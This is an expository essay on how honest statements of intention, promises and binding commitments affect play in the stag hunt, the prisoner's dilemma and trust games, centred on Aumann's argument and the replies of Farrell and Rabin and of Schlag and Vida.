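# Honest statements of intention and binding commitment in cooperation games

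## The games and the difference between saying, promising and being bound

Before two hunters separate, each truthfully tells the other that he plans to hunt the stag. It takes both of them to bring one down, but neither can see what the other does, and neither will be punished for chasing hares instead. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages like these, which are sent before play, bind no one and leave the payoffs unchanged. Political philosophers and economists have long asked how much such messages are worth when the speakers mean them, and the question has recently become a practical one for people who build AI systems that negotiate.

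Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*, a survey for economists, that talk can change the outcome of a game without changing the payoff attached to each outcome, because listeners act on what they hear. If two colleagues want to eat together and agree on a restaurant, both will go there without anyone enforcing the agreement, because neither would rather be somewhere else. Problems arise when their interests differ, even slightly, and working out how much they differ takes some game theory.

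### Three games

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and numbers that measure how good each combination of choices is for each player. A best reply is the choice that gives a player the best result, given what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best reply to everyone else, so no player gains by changing only their own choice. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) connects this idea to situations where no outside mechanism holds people to their agreements. A recommendation about how to play then has to be self-enforcing, meaning that players who know it have no reason to depart from it.

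The stag hunt comes from a remark of Rousseau's, which Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, treats as a miniature of the social contract. Everyone in a deer hunt knows that he must stay at his post, Rousseau wrote, but if a hare passes within reach of one of them he will go off after it without scruple. Farrell and Rabin, following an example of the game theorist Robert Aumann, name the hunters Artemis and Calliope and give them these payoffs, with Artemis's first in each cell:

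| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis does best to hunt whatever Calliope hunts. If Calliope hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting hare. If Calliope hunts hare, Artemis gets 7 from hunting hare and 0 from hunting stag. So there are two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, leaving aside a third in which the hunters choose at random. In the simplest version of the story, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, but here a hare hunter gets slightly more (8 against 7) when the other hunts stag and leaves the hares alone.

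In the prisoner's dilemma, two partners in a joint enterprise, Susan and Roberto, each choose how hard to work. The payoffs are again Farrell and Rabin's:

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan earns 8 rather than 7 from low effort if Roberto works hard, and 6 rather than 5 if he does not. Roberto faces the same payoffs. In the only equilibrium, both choose low effort and earn 6 each, although each would earn 7 if both worked hard.

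In the exchange game, Claudia first decides whether to trust Laura, for instance by delivering goods before payment. If she does, Laura then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust.

| What happens | Claudia | Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Claudia does not trust | 2 | 2 |
| Claudia trusts, Laura honours | 3 | 3 |
| Claudia trusts, Laura abuses | 0 | 5 |

If Claudia trusts Laura, Laura gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Claudia expects her to defect, so she walks out and keeps her 2, although both would have preferred to cooperate and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a trust game. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) defines a broad family of such games by the same two features: the second player is always tempted to defect, and defection leaves the first player worse off than walking out.

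The numbers in all three tables include only what the players get out of the hunt, the work or the trade. A player who feels bad about breaking their word gets less from breaking it, so they are playing a game with different numbers.

### How sure a hunter has to be

Suppose Artemis puts the probability that Calliope will hunt stag at *p*. Hunting stag earns her 9 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Hunting hare earns her 8 with probability *p* and 7 otherwise. Stag is worth it when

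9*p* ≥ 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to 8*p* ≥ 7, or *p* ≥ 7/8. She has to be at least 87.5 per cent sure of Calliope. At even odds the stag is worth 4.5 to her and the hares 7.5, which isn't close.

What van Damme calls deviation losses give the same figure. A hunter who deserts a joint stag hunt loses 1 (8 instead of 9), and one who leaves a joint hare hunt to try for the stag alone loses 7 (0 instead of 7). The threshold is the loss at the hare equilibrium divided by the sum of the two losses, 7/(1 + 7), or 7/8. This makes the hunt a severe test of what words can do, since other stag hunts have lower thresholds. In Skyrms's version, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is always worth 3 and hunting stag alone is worth 0, so the threshold is 3/4. In van Damme's own variant it is 2/3.

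Stag hunting is payoff-dominant, because it gives both hunters more than the other equilibrium does. Hare hunting is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this one means that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other equally likely to hunt either animal. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives the general test for games with two players and two choices, which is to multiply the two players' losses from deviating alone at each equilibrium and pick the equilibrium with the larger product. In this game the product is 7 × 7 = 49 for hare and 1 × 1 = 1 for stag.

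Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the risk with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium, and the better one for both of you. But you need to be 90 per cent confident that the other person will accept to break even, and van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first.

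Theorists disagree about whether payoff dominance or risk dominance should take priority. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory meant to select a single equilibrium in every game. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, notes that they used this example to set the two criteria against each other. They favoured payoff dominance, on the ground that rational players can count on one another's collective good sense. Van Damme finds their arguments less than fully convincing, and he has a result that supports risk dominance. In his model, the value of a hare varies, and each hunter observes it with a slight error. A hunter who sees a very high value will hunt hare no matter what. A hunter who sees a slightly lower value has to allow that the other may have seen the very high one, and so also leans towards hare. The same reasoning then applies to successively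 lower values. Similar reasoning starts from very low values and favours stag at successively higher ones. The two lines of reasoning meet at the value where neither equilibrium is riskier than the other, so each hunter ends up playing whichever one is risk-dominant.

Real people are less cautious than that. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, reports a series of laboratory experiments in which stag was the most common choice in the first round. Groups that went on playing then settled on all stag or all hare, depending on the mix they had started with. Beliefs about the other players do the work here, and beliefs are something talk might change. In the stag hunt an announcement has a definite job, which is to lift the hearer's *p* from somewhere below 7/8 to somewhere above it. (Aumann argued in 1990 that it cannot do this job, since Artemis would like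 Calliope to go after the stag whatever Artemis herself intends.)

The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold. Low effort beats high effort by 1 at every value of *p*, so Susan could be certain that Roberto will work hard and still do better by slacking. The exchange game has a threshold for Claudia, since trusting is worthwhile if she thinks Laura will honour the trust with a probability of at least 2/3. But Laura would gain 2 by breaking that trust, which gives Claudia a reason to doubt her.

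All of this assumes that the players meet only once. Skyrms shows that the prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt if they may meet again. Suppose that each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, and that each player either always slacks or cooperates conditionally, working hard until the other slacks and slacking from then on. With Susan and Roberto's payoffs, two conditional cooperators can expect a total of 17.5 each, and two slackers 15 each. When a slacker meets a conditional cooperator, the slacker can expect 17 and the cooperator 14. This is a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3, meaning that conditional cooperation has the higher expected payoff only if the other player is more than 2/3 likely to choose it too. Skyrms observes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into the stag hunt's problem of trust without solving it.

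### Four things a hunter might mean

"I'll hunt stag" is an ordinary English sentence, and Artemis could use it to do any of four quite different things.

She might be stating an intention, which means reporting what she now plans to do. Her statement is sincere if it matches her plan when she speaks. Nothing she does afterwards can make it insincere, although it may make Calliope doubt that it was sincere.

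When Artemis says she will hunt stag, she might be making a prediction about herself rather than stating an intention, using the same sort of evidence anyone else could use. "I'll probably oversleep" is a prediction of this kind, not a plan. People can also intend to do something they predict they probably won't do. A smoker on a sixth attempt to quit may fully intend to stop but, judging by the first five, put the chances at one in four. If Artemis comes home with a hare, her prediction was wrong, but a statement of intention may still have been true when she made it.

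Artemis might instead be promising, which means giving the hearer a claim on what she later does. Pratt (2014), in *Some Features of Promises and Their Obligations*, argues that a speaker promises only by communicating an intention to take on an obligation to the hearer. Communicating an intention to hunt stag is not enough. Artemis can drop a plan whenever she likes, but Calliope is the one who can release her from a promise. Roth, in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, identifies this power of release as a distinctive feature of promises. Promise-keeping means doing what one said one would do even when another action has come to look better. It concerns conduct, and people can make promises without keeping them.

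The last possibility is that she is announcing a binding commitment, which is an arrangement that removes the option of deviating or makes deviating worse for her than complying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) illustrates the difference between promising and being bound with a story from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Two soldiers man mortars against an advancing enemy. If both stay, they halt the attack but are almost certainly injured; if both flee, the enemy captures them; if only one flees, he escapes and the other dies. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The soldiers could pledge to stay, but neither has much reason to believe the other's pledge, and a soldier who does believe it can exploit it by running. Chaining themselves to the mortars would solve the problem. Ullmann-Margalit thought that moral norms can bind people as the chains would,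 provided that people really are committed to keeping promises and to punishing those who break them.

Most binding commitments work by penalizing a breach rather than making it impossible. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) models one in which a player proposes a deal about who will adopt which technology, and anyone who accepts and then breaks it must compensate a partner who kept to it. The model includes "fake committers", who accept the deal, do the opposite and pay the compensation. Such a deal binds a player only if the forfeit exceeds the gain from breaking it, since a smaller forfeit reduces that gain without removing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, low effort gains a player 1 whatever the partner does, so a forfeit of more than 1 makes high effort the better choice. Abusing trust gains Laura 2, so her forfeit has to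 exceed 2.

In the stag hunt, the forfeit would have to exceed 7 to make stag the better choice even for a hunter who expects the other to desert. But hunters who trust each other need no forfeit, because both choosing stag is already an equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson make the same point when they say that reaching the efficient outcome does not require a binding agreement.

### Honest and still unreliable

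A speaker can be sincere and still not do what she said, because plans change. A revision is a change of plan between a sincere statement and the action, and doubt can cause one. Suppose Artemis sets out 95 per cent sure that Calliope will hunt stag. Her expected payoff is then 8.55 from the stag and 7.95 from the hares, so she plans to hunt stag and says so. On the way to her post she remembers that Calliope kept glancing at some hare tracks, and her confidence drops to 80 per cent. The expected payoffs are now 7.2 from the stag and 7.8 from the hares. Artemis goes after the hares, and Calliope, who stayed at her post, gets nothing, although neither of them lied. Calliope could have been certain that Artemis was honest and still have put the chance of her staying with the stag below 7/8.

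In the exchange game, cooperation can fail even if neither player doubts the other. Laura honestly tells Claudia that she intends to pay, and Claudia delivers the goods. Claudia can now do nothing more that would affect Laura, and paying would reduce Laura's payoff from 5 to 3. Thomas Hobbes gave this reasoning to a character he called the Foole, who holds that it can be reasonable to break a covenant once the other side has performed. The only change since Laura stated her intention is that it is now her turn to act, as she has learned nothing new about Claudia or the goods.

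If Laura had worked out beforehand that she would take the 5, she could not sincerely have said that she planned to pay. If she never lies, she would have had to keep quiet or say something vague, and Claudia might have guessed why. Claudia has more to fear if Laura has not thought that far ahead, because Laura can then sincerely say she plans to pay and compare her payoffs only after the goods have arrived.

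## Aumann's argument that agreeing to hunt stag enforces nothing

Aumann published his argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), a chapter in a book honouring the economist Jacques Drèze, but other game theorists already knew it. His two players have the same payoffs as Artemis and Calliope, but he calls them Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob agree to hunt stag, then separate, and each chooses alone what to hunt.

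Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, meaning and games*, quote the passage in which Alice thinks it over. She is a careful person who would have hunted hare if there had been no agreement. She is about to hunt stag when it occurs to her that Bob may not trust her, and may be planning to hunt hare in spite of what they agreed. Would a Bob like that have refused to agree? Alice looks at what he stands to get:

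| Bob's payoff | Alice hunts stag | Alice hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob hunts stag** | 9 | 0 |
| **Bob hunts hare** | 8 | 7 |

Whichever animal Bob hunts, he does better if Alice hunts stag. He would therefore agree to hunt stag whatever he planned to hunt, so Alice can't infer his plan from his agreement. Bob can reason the same way about Alice. In Aumann's words, the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, 1998). Alice therefore hunts hare, as she would have without the agreement.

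The Bob Alice is worried about would hunt stag if he were sure that she would too, since he would get 9 instead of 8. He hunts hare because he is afraid that she will, not because he wants to cheat her. Once he has decided to hunt hare, he would still like her to hunt stag, because then she won't compete with him for hares.

Probabilities make the point more exact. Suppose Alice starts out thinking that Bob plans to hunt stag with probability *p*. If he does, he is certain to agree to it. If he plans to hunt hare, he agrees to stag anyway with probability *q*. Once he has agreed, her probability that he plans to hunt stag becomes

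*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

When *q* is 1, as in Aumann's case, this equals *p* and she has learned nothing. When *q* is lower, she learns something from the agreement, though it may not be enough. If she starts from even odds, she reaches the 7/8 she needs only if *q* is at most 1/7. A Bob who plans to hunt hare would then have to decline the agreement at least six times in seven.

### What the conclusion rests on

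Alice's caution determines what she does without an agreement, and Aumann claims that she does the same thing with one. If she had been inclined to hunt stag from the start, she would still hunt stag after making the agreement. Van Damme puts the claim in terms of trust, which talk before the game cannot create if the players did not already have it.

The payoffs matter more. Demichelis and Weibull point out that the argument holds only if the 8 in the table is at least as large as the 7. It would fail if hares were easier to catch with two people driving them, so that a lone hare hunter got only 6. Bob would then want Alice to hunt hare if he planned to do so himself, and would have no reason to let her think he was going after the stag. His agreement to hunt stag would therefore be good evidence that he planned to. In the simplest stag hunts, where a hare is worth the same whatever the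 other hunter does, a Bob who plans to hunt hare neither gains nor loses by misleading Alice.

Aumann's argument depends above all on Bob's willingness to lie. If Bob plans to hunt hare, he still agrees to hunt stag, to gain 1. Demichelis and Weibull note that Aumann, like almost all of economics, leaves out any preference against dishonesty. If Bob could not lie, *q* would be 0, and his statement that he planned to hunt stag would prove that he planned to when he made it.

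Alice also makes a less obvious assumption, that what Bob says doesn't change his own plan. But if Bob thinks he has convinced her, he has a new reason to hunt stag, and Aumann's critics challenged him on this point.

### Self-committing and self-signaling messages

Farrell and Rabin set out two tests that show what Aumann's hunters have and what they lack. They begin with Susan and Roberto, colleagues who want to eat together in a town with three good eateries and a poor one by the railway station. Eating together is worth 3 to each at a good place and 1 at the station. Eating apart is worth nothing, or −2 to whoever is alone at the station. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2."

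Roberto can reason that Susan would want him to believe her message only if it were true, since sending him to the wrong eatery would leave her eating alone. A message that the speaker wants believed only if it is true is self-signaling. Roberto can also reason that if Susan thinks he believes her, she will expect to find him at Eatery 2 and will want to go there. This makes the message self-committing, meaning that if the hearer believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out.

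The question of what Susan will want to do does not arise when people talk about fixed facts, such as a job applicant's ability, because an employer's belief does not make an applicant more able. A statement of intention can change the speaker's incentives, because it changes what she expects the hearer to do. Susan's statement passes both tests, and Farrell and Rabin conclude that she can secure a payoff of 3 by naming a good eatery. If the two could not talk and met at the station because it was the obvious place, they would get 1 each.

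In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will put in high effort" fails both tests. Susan wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do herself, because his effort raises her payoff from 5 to 7 if she works hard and from 6 to 8 if she slacks. Even if he believes her, each of them still gets a higher payoff by slacking. Farrell and Rabin conclude that talking cannot get two purely self-interested players to cooperate. They add that experimental subjects often behave as if they would rather cooperate with a partner who cooperates, and that preference turns the dilemma into a different game.

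In the stag hunt, Bob's statement "I'll hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signaling. It is self-committing because, if Bob expects Alice to believe it and hunt stag, he gets 9 from hunting stag and only 8 from hunting hares. It is not self-signaling because Bob would want Alice to believe it even if he planned to hunt hares.

Farrell and Rabin find the same pattern when firms collude. Two firms supply a market, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each has been maximizing its short-run profit, given the other's output. Then one says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Farrell and Rabin read this as a proposal that each firm produce half a monopolist's output until one exceeds its share, after which both return to their old output. If the firms care enough about future profits, neither gains by breaking the arrangement, so the invitation is self-committing. But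 a firm with no intention of cutting its output would also like its rival to cut, because it would earn more for one period and at worst both would then return to their old output.

Susan and Roberto's repeated dilemma works the same way. A player who always slacks does better against a conditional cooperator than against another slacker, and so would like to be mistaken for a conditional cooperator.

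A harsher penalty would change this. If breaking the arrangement left both firms much worse off than if they had never tried it, a firm that meant to cheat would not want its rival to accept, and the invitation would be self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin still think the milder invitations could do harm. Antitrust law discourages competitors from talking to each other about prices, and they think that experiments and common sense generally support the law. If they are right, talk that fails the self-signaling test still affects what people do, and Aumann's conclusion is too strong as a description of actual behavior.

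### Why ignoring talk is always an equilibrium

Game theory has a more general problem with talk, even when the speaker has no reason to lie. Suppose Roberto ignores what Susan says about where she will go for dinner. Susan then has no reason to match her words to her destination, and may as well name a restaurant at random. If she does, Roberto is right to ignore her. Neither can gain by changing only their own behaviour, so this is an equilibrium, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. Every game has one when talk doesn't affect the payoffs, because the reasoning assumes nothing else about them.

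The definition of equilibrium also does not require words to have their usual meanings. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant who says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low. This is an equilibrium too, as long as the employer understands the code.

Farrell and Rabin do not believe that people who share a language treat each other's statements as noise, as in the babbling view. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They may end up disbelieving it.

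This is a good reason to set babbling aside, but it does not answer Aumann's argument. Alice understands what Bob has agreed to. She asks, as a sensible listener should, why he would want her to believe he will hunt stag, and finds that he would want this whether or not he planned to do it.

### Those who accepted the argument

Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, and so to hunting stag. They discussed Aumann's argument in a postscript to their 1988 book and conceded that free communication might not lead players to the better equilibrium. In a passage that van Damme quotes, they wrote that anyone who regards payoff dominance as essential to rational play "must explicitly incorporate it into one's concept of rationality". They kept the criterion as an assumption about what rational players are like, which players could not establish by talk alone.

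Harsanyi later gave it up. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one. Van Damme reports that in the new theory Harsanyi looks for the least risky equilibrium, which in Aumann's game is hunting hare, and does not use payoff comparisons.

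Farrell and Rabin say they see the force of Aumann's argument, but they suspect that talk will help a good deal in getting the hunters to hunt stag. This is a judgement about people, which they do not support with a model of the stag hunt. It fits a remark elsewhere in their survey that people seem to lie less, and question one another less, than game theory suggests they should. If so, *q* is below 1 for real hunters, but we cannot tell from the remark whether it is as low as 1/7.

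### Speaking before or after the choice

Farrell had already answered Aumann in 1988, after the two discussed the matter privately. According to Schlag and Vida's *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria* (2013), Farrell agreed with Aumann about a speaker who has already chosen what to do, but not about one who has yet to choose.

Suppose Bob has already set his snares for hares and cannot go back. He gets 8 if Alice hunts stag and 7 if she doesn't, so he will tell her that he is at the stag's post, and she will be right to ignore him. Now suppose that Bob speaks before he chooses. If he says "stag" and expects Alice to believe him, he expects her to go to the stag's post. He would get 9 by joining her there and 8 by going after hares, so breaking his word would leave him 1 worse off.

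Aumann could reply that his Bob is also free when he makes the agreement, but that he chooses later, alone, and hunts hare because he doubts Alice. The disagreement is then about whether Bob expects Alice to believe him. If he does, he has a reason to do as he said. Otherwise, he still has the same reason to hunt hare, and he may as well say "stag" in case it persuades her. Both accounts are consistent, and we cannot tell from the payoffs alone which Bob Alice is dealing with.

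### A model in which people believe what they can

In *Believing When Credible*, Schlag and Vida (2020) turn Farrell's point about timing into a formal result. In their model, Bob first tells Alice which set of messages, called a language, he will choose from. The stag hunt has two languages. One lets Bob say either "stag" or "hare". The other contains only the message "stag or hare", which amounts to saying nothing. Bob then sends a message and chooses his action out of Alice's sight, after which Alice chooses hers.

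Schlag and Vida call a language credible if there is an equilibrium in which every message would be true and Alice would believe it, including the messages Bob does not send. They assume that whenever Bob picks a credible language, he tells the truth and Alice believes him.

The detailed language is credible because each of its messages would be true if Alice believed it. If Bob says "hare" and Alice believes him, she hunts hare, and he does best to hunt hare too, for 7 rather than 0. If he says "stag" and she believes him, she hunts stag, and he does best to hunt stag too, for 9 rather than 8. Bob can therefore guarantee himself 9 by choosing this language and saying "stag". No equilibrium can give him less, because he would switch to the detailed language. He can get 9 only if both of them hunt stag, so that is the only possible outcome.

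Schlag and Vida then change the order, so that Bob secretly chooses his action before he picks a language and speaks. The detailed language is now credible only if he would truthfully report whichever action he has taken. If he has chosen hare, he gets 7 by admitting it and 8 by saying "stag", so he would lie. Only the empty language is credible, and talk no longer rules anything out. The hunters may still both hunt stag, but they may also both hunt hare or choose at random. According to Schlag and Vida, this difference between the two orders matches the laboratory results of Charness (2000).

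In the version where Bob talks about his plans, the model has an equilibrium in which he picks the empty language, which conveys no information, and both still hunt stag. They do so because both know that he could have said "stag" and that Alice would have believed him.

The result extends to many games in which one player's higher investment or effort makes the other's more worthwhile, but talking about plans is not always better than talking about past choices. Schlag and Vida construct a game in which each player has three choices and both always receive the same payoff. The best outcome gives each player 5 and requires the speaker to choose an action called T. But the speaker also chooses T with some probability in every other equilibrium, where each player expects less than 1. "I won't play T" therefore can't truthfully describe an equilibrium plan, so no language that contains it, or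 any other message that leaves out T, is credible. Talk about plans therefore cannot rule out the bad equilibria. Talk can rule them out if the speaker acts first and then reports his choice, because he shares the listener's interests and has no reason to misreport it.

### What the model takes for granted

Schlag and Vida assume that Alice is willing to believe Bob, rather than deriving this from anything more basic. They do so to rule out babbling, and their criticism of a 2013 model by the economist Ro'i Zultan shows how much depends on the assumption. Zultan treats the speaker as two players, one choosing the message and the other the action, and also finds that only talk about plans can support hunting stag. But Schlag and Vida point out that his model has another equilibrium, in which the hunters choose at random after one message and both hunt hare after the other. With Aumann's payoffs,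 choosing at random is worth 7.875 to the speaker and both hunting hare is worth 7, so he sends the first message and has no way to secure the 9 he would get if both hunted stag.

Jamison, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reaches efficient outcomes in a different way. His players can send as many messages as they like before the game. He too has to make assumptions about which statements about future actions players find credible, but his are minimal.

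Schlag and Vida's test of credibility for talk about plans is in effect Farrell and Rabin's self-committing test, applied to every message in the language. It omits Aumann's question of whether a Bob with a different plan would have said the same thing, because in their model Bob chooses his action only after he speaks and so has no hidden plan to lie about. When Bob acts first, the question does apply, and Schlag and Vida give the same answer as Aumann. Their model makes Farrell's position precise, but it would not persuade an Alice who suspects that Bob decided before he spoke.

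They think that a willingness to believe is most natural among people who know each other. Bob also has to count on Alice's willingness to believe, since he will hunt the stag only if he is at least 7/8 sure that she will too.

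## What talk achieves when no player ever lies

Aumann's argument relies on Bob being able to agree to hunt stag while planning to hunt hare. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob are never-lying players, who make only sincere statements of intention but may stay silent, speak vaguely or change plans later. They are still self-interested and care only about their own payoffs in the table. Each knows all this about the other, and knows that the other knows it.

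Theorists have mostly studied milder kinds of honesty. Schlag and Vida mention models in which the speaker tells the truth with some probability, or whenever he would gain nothing by lying, or unless the gain from a lie outweighs its drawbacks for him. A player who never lies is the extreme case, since no gain is large enough to make him lie. The derivations below apply this case to the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the exchange game. They are original and based on the payoffs, except where a source is cited.

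### When "stag" has to be true

A proof in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) shows why messages can be uninformative when players may lie. In the model, a sender chooses between two messages, neither of which directly affects payoffs, before he and the receiver act. "Bad" senders never cooperate, but they do better the more likely the receiver is to cooperate. If one message made cooperation more likely, bad senders would send it too, so in equilibrium the receiver learns nothing from either message. Aumann's Bob is in the same position, because he wants Alice to hunt stag whatever he plans to do.

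The proof assumes that bad senders can choose whichever message works better. If Bob never lies, he doesn't have that choice, so when he says "I plan to hunt stag", Alice can be certain that he does, even if she thought it unlikely before. She can believe him even though the message still isn't self-signaling, since Bob would want her to believe it even if it were false.

A shared language alone would not ensure that the players choose stag. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) discusses a model by the economist Pei-yu Lo in which both players know what the messages mean and expect each other to behave rationally, but the speaker need not be honest. With Aumann's payoffs, both stag and hare remain possible in this model.

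*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) treats the stag hunt as solved once one player can say "Stag" and be understood, since the other will believe that the speaker intends to hunt stag and will hunt it too. If the players never lie, this belief is justified. But a player may never form the intention to hunt stag, or may form it, state it truthfully and then drop it.

### Bob has to have the plan before he can state it

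A self-interested Bob plans to hunt stag only if he is at least 7/8 sure that Alice will hunt it too. The main thing that could persuade her is Bob telling her that he will hunt stag. So he can sincerely say this only if he already expects it to persuade her.

If plans never change, and both players know this, then when Bob says "stag", Alice knows that he will hunt it. She gets 9 by joining him and 8 by hunting hare, so she joins him. Bob can work this out before he speaks. He plans to hunt stag and truthfully says so, because this gives him 9 and no plan to hunt hare can give him more than 8. Schlag and Vida's speaker also gets 9, but they had to assume that Alice would believe any credible statement, whereas here she believes Bob because he never lies.

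The conclusion is fragile because it depends on how Bob expects Alice to treat his message. Ellingsen and Östling's model shows how an honest speaker can go wrong. Its players differ in how many steps of reasoning they use. A one-step player assumes that the other player acts at random and ignores messages, a two-step player assumes that he faces a one-step player, and so on. Players only slightly prefer honesty, but when just one of them speaks, that preference is enough to make every speaker state his true intention.

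A one-step speaker in this model says "hare" and hunts hare. He thinks the listener will ignore his message and is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, which makes hare the better choice. A two-step speaker expects the listener to respond to his message, so he says "stag" and hunts stag. Both are honest. Any listener who reasons at all would hunt stag after hearing "stag", even the two-step listener, who doesn't expect to hear it. With such a listener, the one-step speaker gets 7 instead of 9 because he doesn't expect his message to have any effect.

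Ellingsen and Östling also describe a game in which the listener may doubt that the speaker is rational. The first player can take a safe 10, or choose an action that pays 11 if the second player cooperates and 0 otherwise. The second player always does better by cooperating, so talk would be unnecessary if the first player were certain that the second was rational. But she has to be at least 10/11 sure of cooperation for the risk to be worthwhile, and Ellingsen and Östling think many people would take the safe 10. An honest "I'm going to cooperate" from the second player helps by reassuring her that he has understood the game.

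### One statement in eight

Aumann's Alice had second thoughts after making the agreement, and nothing suggests she was lying when she made it. A rule against insincere statements would not have stopped her from changing her mind.

Honesty changes what Alice has to worry about. In the original story, she suspects that Bob never trusted her and agreed anyway. If Bob never lies, that can't have happened, because if he had distrusted her that much, he would have been planning to hunt hare and could not have said "stag". To doubt him now, Alice has to suppose that he meant it and has since changed his mind.

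She still has to be 7/8 sure that Bob will be at the stag's post, so he can change his mind after at most one in eight of his sincere statements. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to whether Bob sticks to his plan instead of whether he is honest. The limit is higher in other stag hunts, at one in four with Skyrms's payoffs and one in three in van Damme's variant.

The limit gets tighter if Alice isn't sure that Bob is honest. In *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, Chen (2011) studies this kind of uncertainty in a game where the sender may be honest and the receiver may take every message at face value. The messages are about what the sender knows rather than what he plans. Senders who are free to lie exaggerate, and receivers become sceptical. A receiver may even respond more moderately to a bolder claim. When honest senders and naive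 receivers become very rare, senders use only the highest messages.

In the hunting game, the equivalent of exaggeration is for every dishonest hare hunter to say "stag". Suppose Alice initially thinks Bob is equally likely to plan to hunt stag or hare, and that 95 per cent of speakers never lie. After hearing "stag", she is about 95.2 per cent sure that he plans to hunt it. For her to be 7/8 confident that he will actually do so, the chance that he changes his plan can now be only about one in twelve. Chen's model has no counterpart to this risk, because facts, unlike plans, don't change when someone has second thoughts.

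An honest statement of intention also becomes less reliable with time. If a hunter who has said "stag" has a 2 per cent chance of changing his mind each hour, the chance that he still holds to his plan is 88.6 per cent after six hours and 86.8 per cent after seven. Alice can rely on his statement after six hours but not after seven.

It would be even better if Bob spoke after making his choice. When speakers may lie, speaking before choosing works better, both in Schlag and Vida's stag hunt and in Zultan's *Timing of messages and the Aumann conjecture* (2013). But if Bob is also honest about what he has done, he can't set his snares and then claim to be at the stag's post. Alice then learns everything from "I'm at the stag's post, and I can't leave it now" that she would from "I plan to hunt stag", and Bob can no longer change his mind.

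### When each fears the other's second thoughts

After both hunters have sincerely said "stag", each still has to choose between keeping to the plan and dropping it. The payoffs haven't changed, so this choice is another stag hunt. It is an equilibrium for both to keep to the plan, and also for both to drop it. The conversation has improved their starting point, since each now knows that the other was planning to hunt stag when they spoke.

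Small doubts can add up. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Bob will wander off for reasons unrelated to her, such as the cold or a passing hare. That alone is well within the limit. But she also thinks that, if he doesn't wander off, there is a 10 per cent chance he will leave because he considers her too unreliable to wait for. The total chance that he leaves is 5 per cent plus 10 per cent of the remaining 95, or 14.5 per cent. The stag is now worth about 7.70 to her and the hares about 7.86, so she leaves.

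Bob may be making the same calculation about her, in which case both leave, although neither lied and each thought the other only 5 per cent likely to wander off without a strategic reason. A hunter with slightly smaller doubts could still leave because of an additional doubt, such as whether the other hunter has just made this calculation.

In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989, such doubts about doubts can make coordinated action impossible. Two players' computers automatically confirm each message they receive, but any message may get lost, so the sender of the last confirmation can't tell whether it arrived, and the players lack common knowledge. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result also holds when messages follow a more realistic timing, and when there are more than two players who meet in public but never all at once. Hunters who hear each other perfectly can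 get into similar trouble if each is unsure how firmly the other will hold to the plan, or how firmly the other expects them to hold to it.

Talking again helps. If Alice and Bob can call to each other just before they choose, a sincere "still stag" removes any doubts that have built up since their first conversation, though they could still change their minds in the last few moments. A hunter who has already changed his mind can't say "still stag" without lying, so a failure to answer would also be some evidence that he has.

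### Silence and vague answers

A player who never lies can always say something true without committing to one action. Demichelis and Weibull assume that any natural language has a message for each action and at least one message that fits every action, such as "I promise nothing". In the stag hunt, "stag or hare" fits both actions, so Bob can say it truthfully whatever he plans. Alice learns nothing from its literal meaning, but she may learn something from the fact that he didn't say "stag".

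How much Alice learns from Bob's answer depends on who else would have given it. Suppose that some hunters have already set their snares and will hunt hare regardless. If Alice responds to silence by hunting stag, these hunters will keep quiet and collect 8 instead of the 7 they would get if she hunted hare. Hunting stag is worthwhile for her only if they make up at most one in eight of the silent hunters. If there are more of them, she will respond to silence by hunting hare. Any Bob who plans to hunt stag then has to say so, or he will hunt it alone. Since only hare hunters stay silent, Alice can infer that Bob will hunt hare if he says nothing, or if he says "stag or hare", which reveals no more than silence.

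With fewer hare hunters about, Schlag and Vida's silent agreement can survive, and both hunt stag because Bob could have said "stag".

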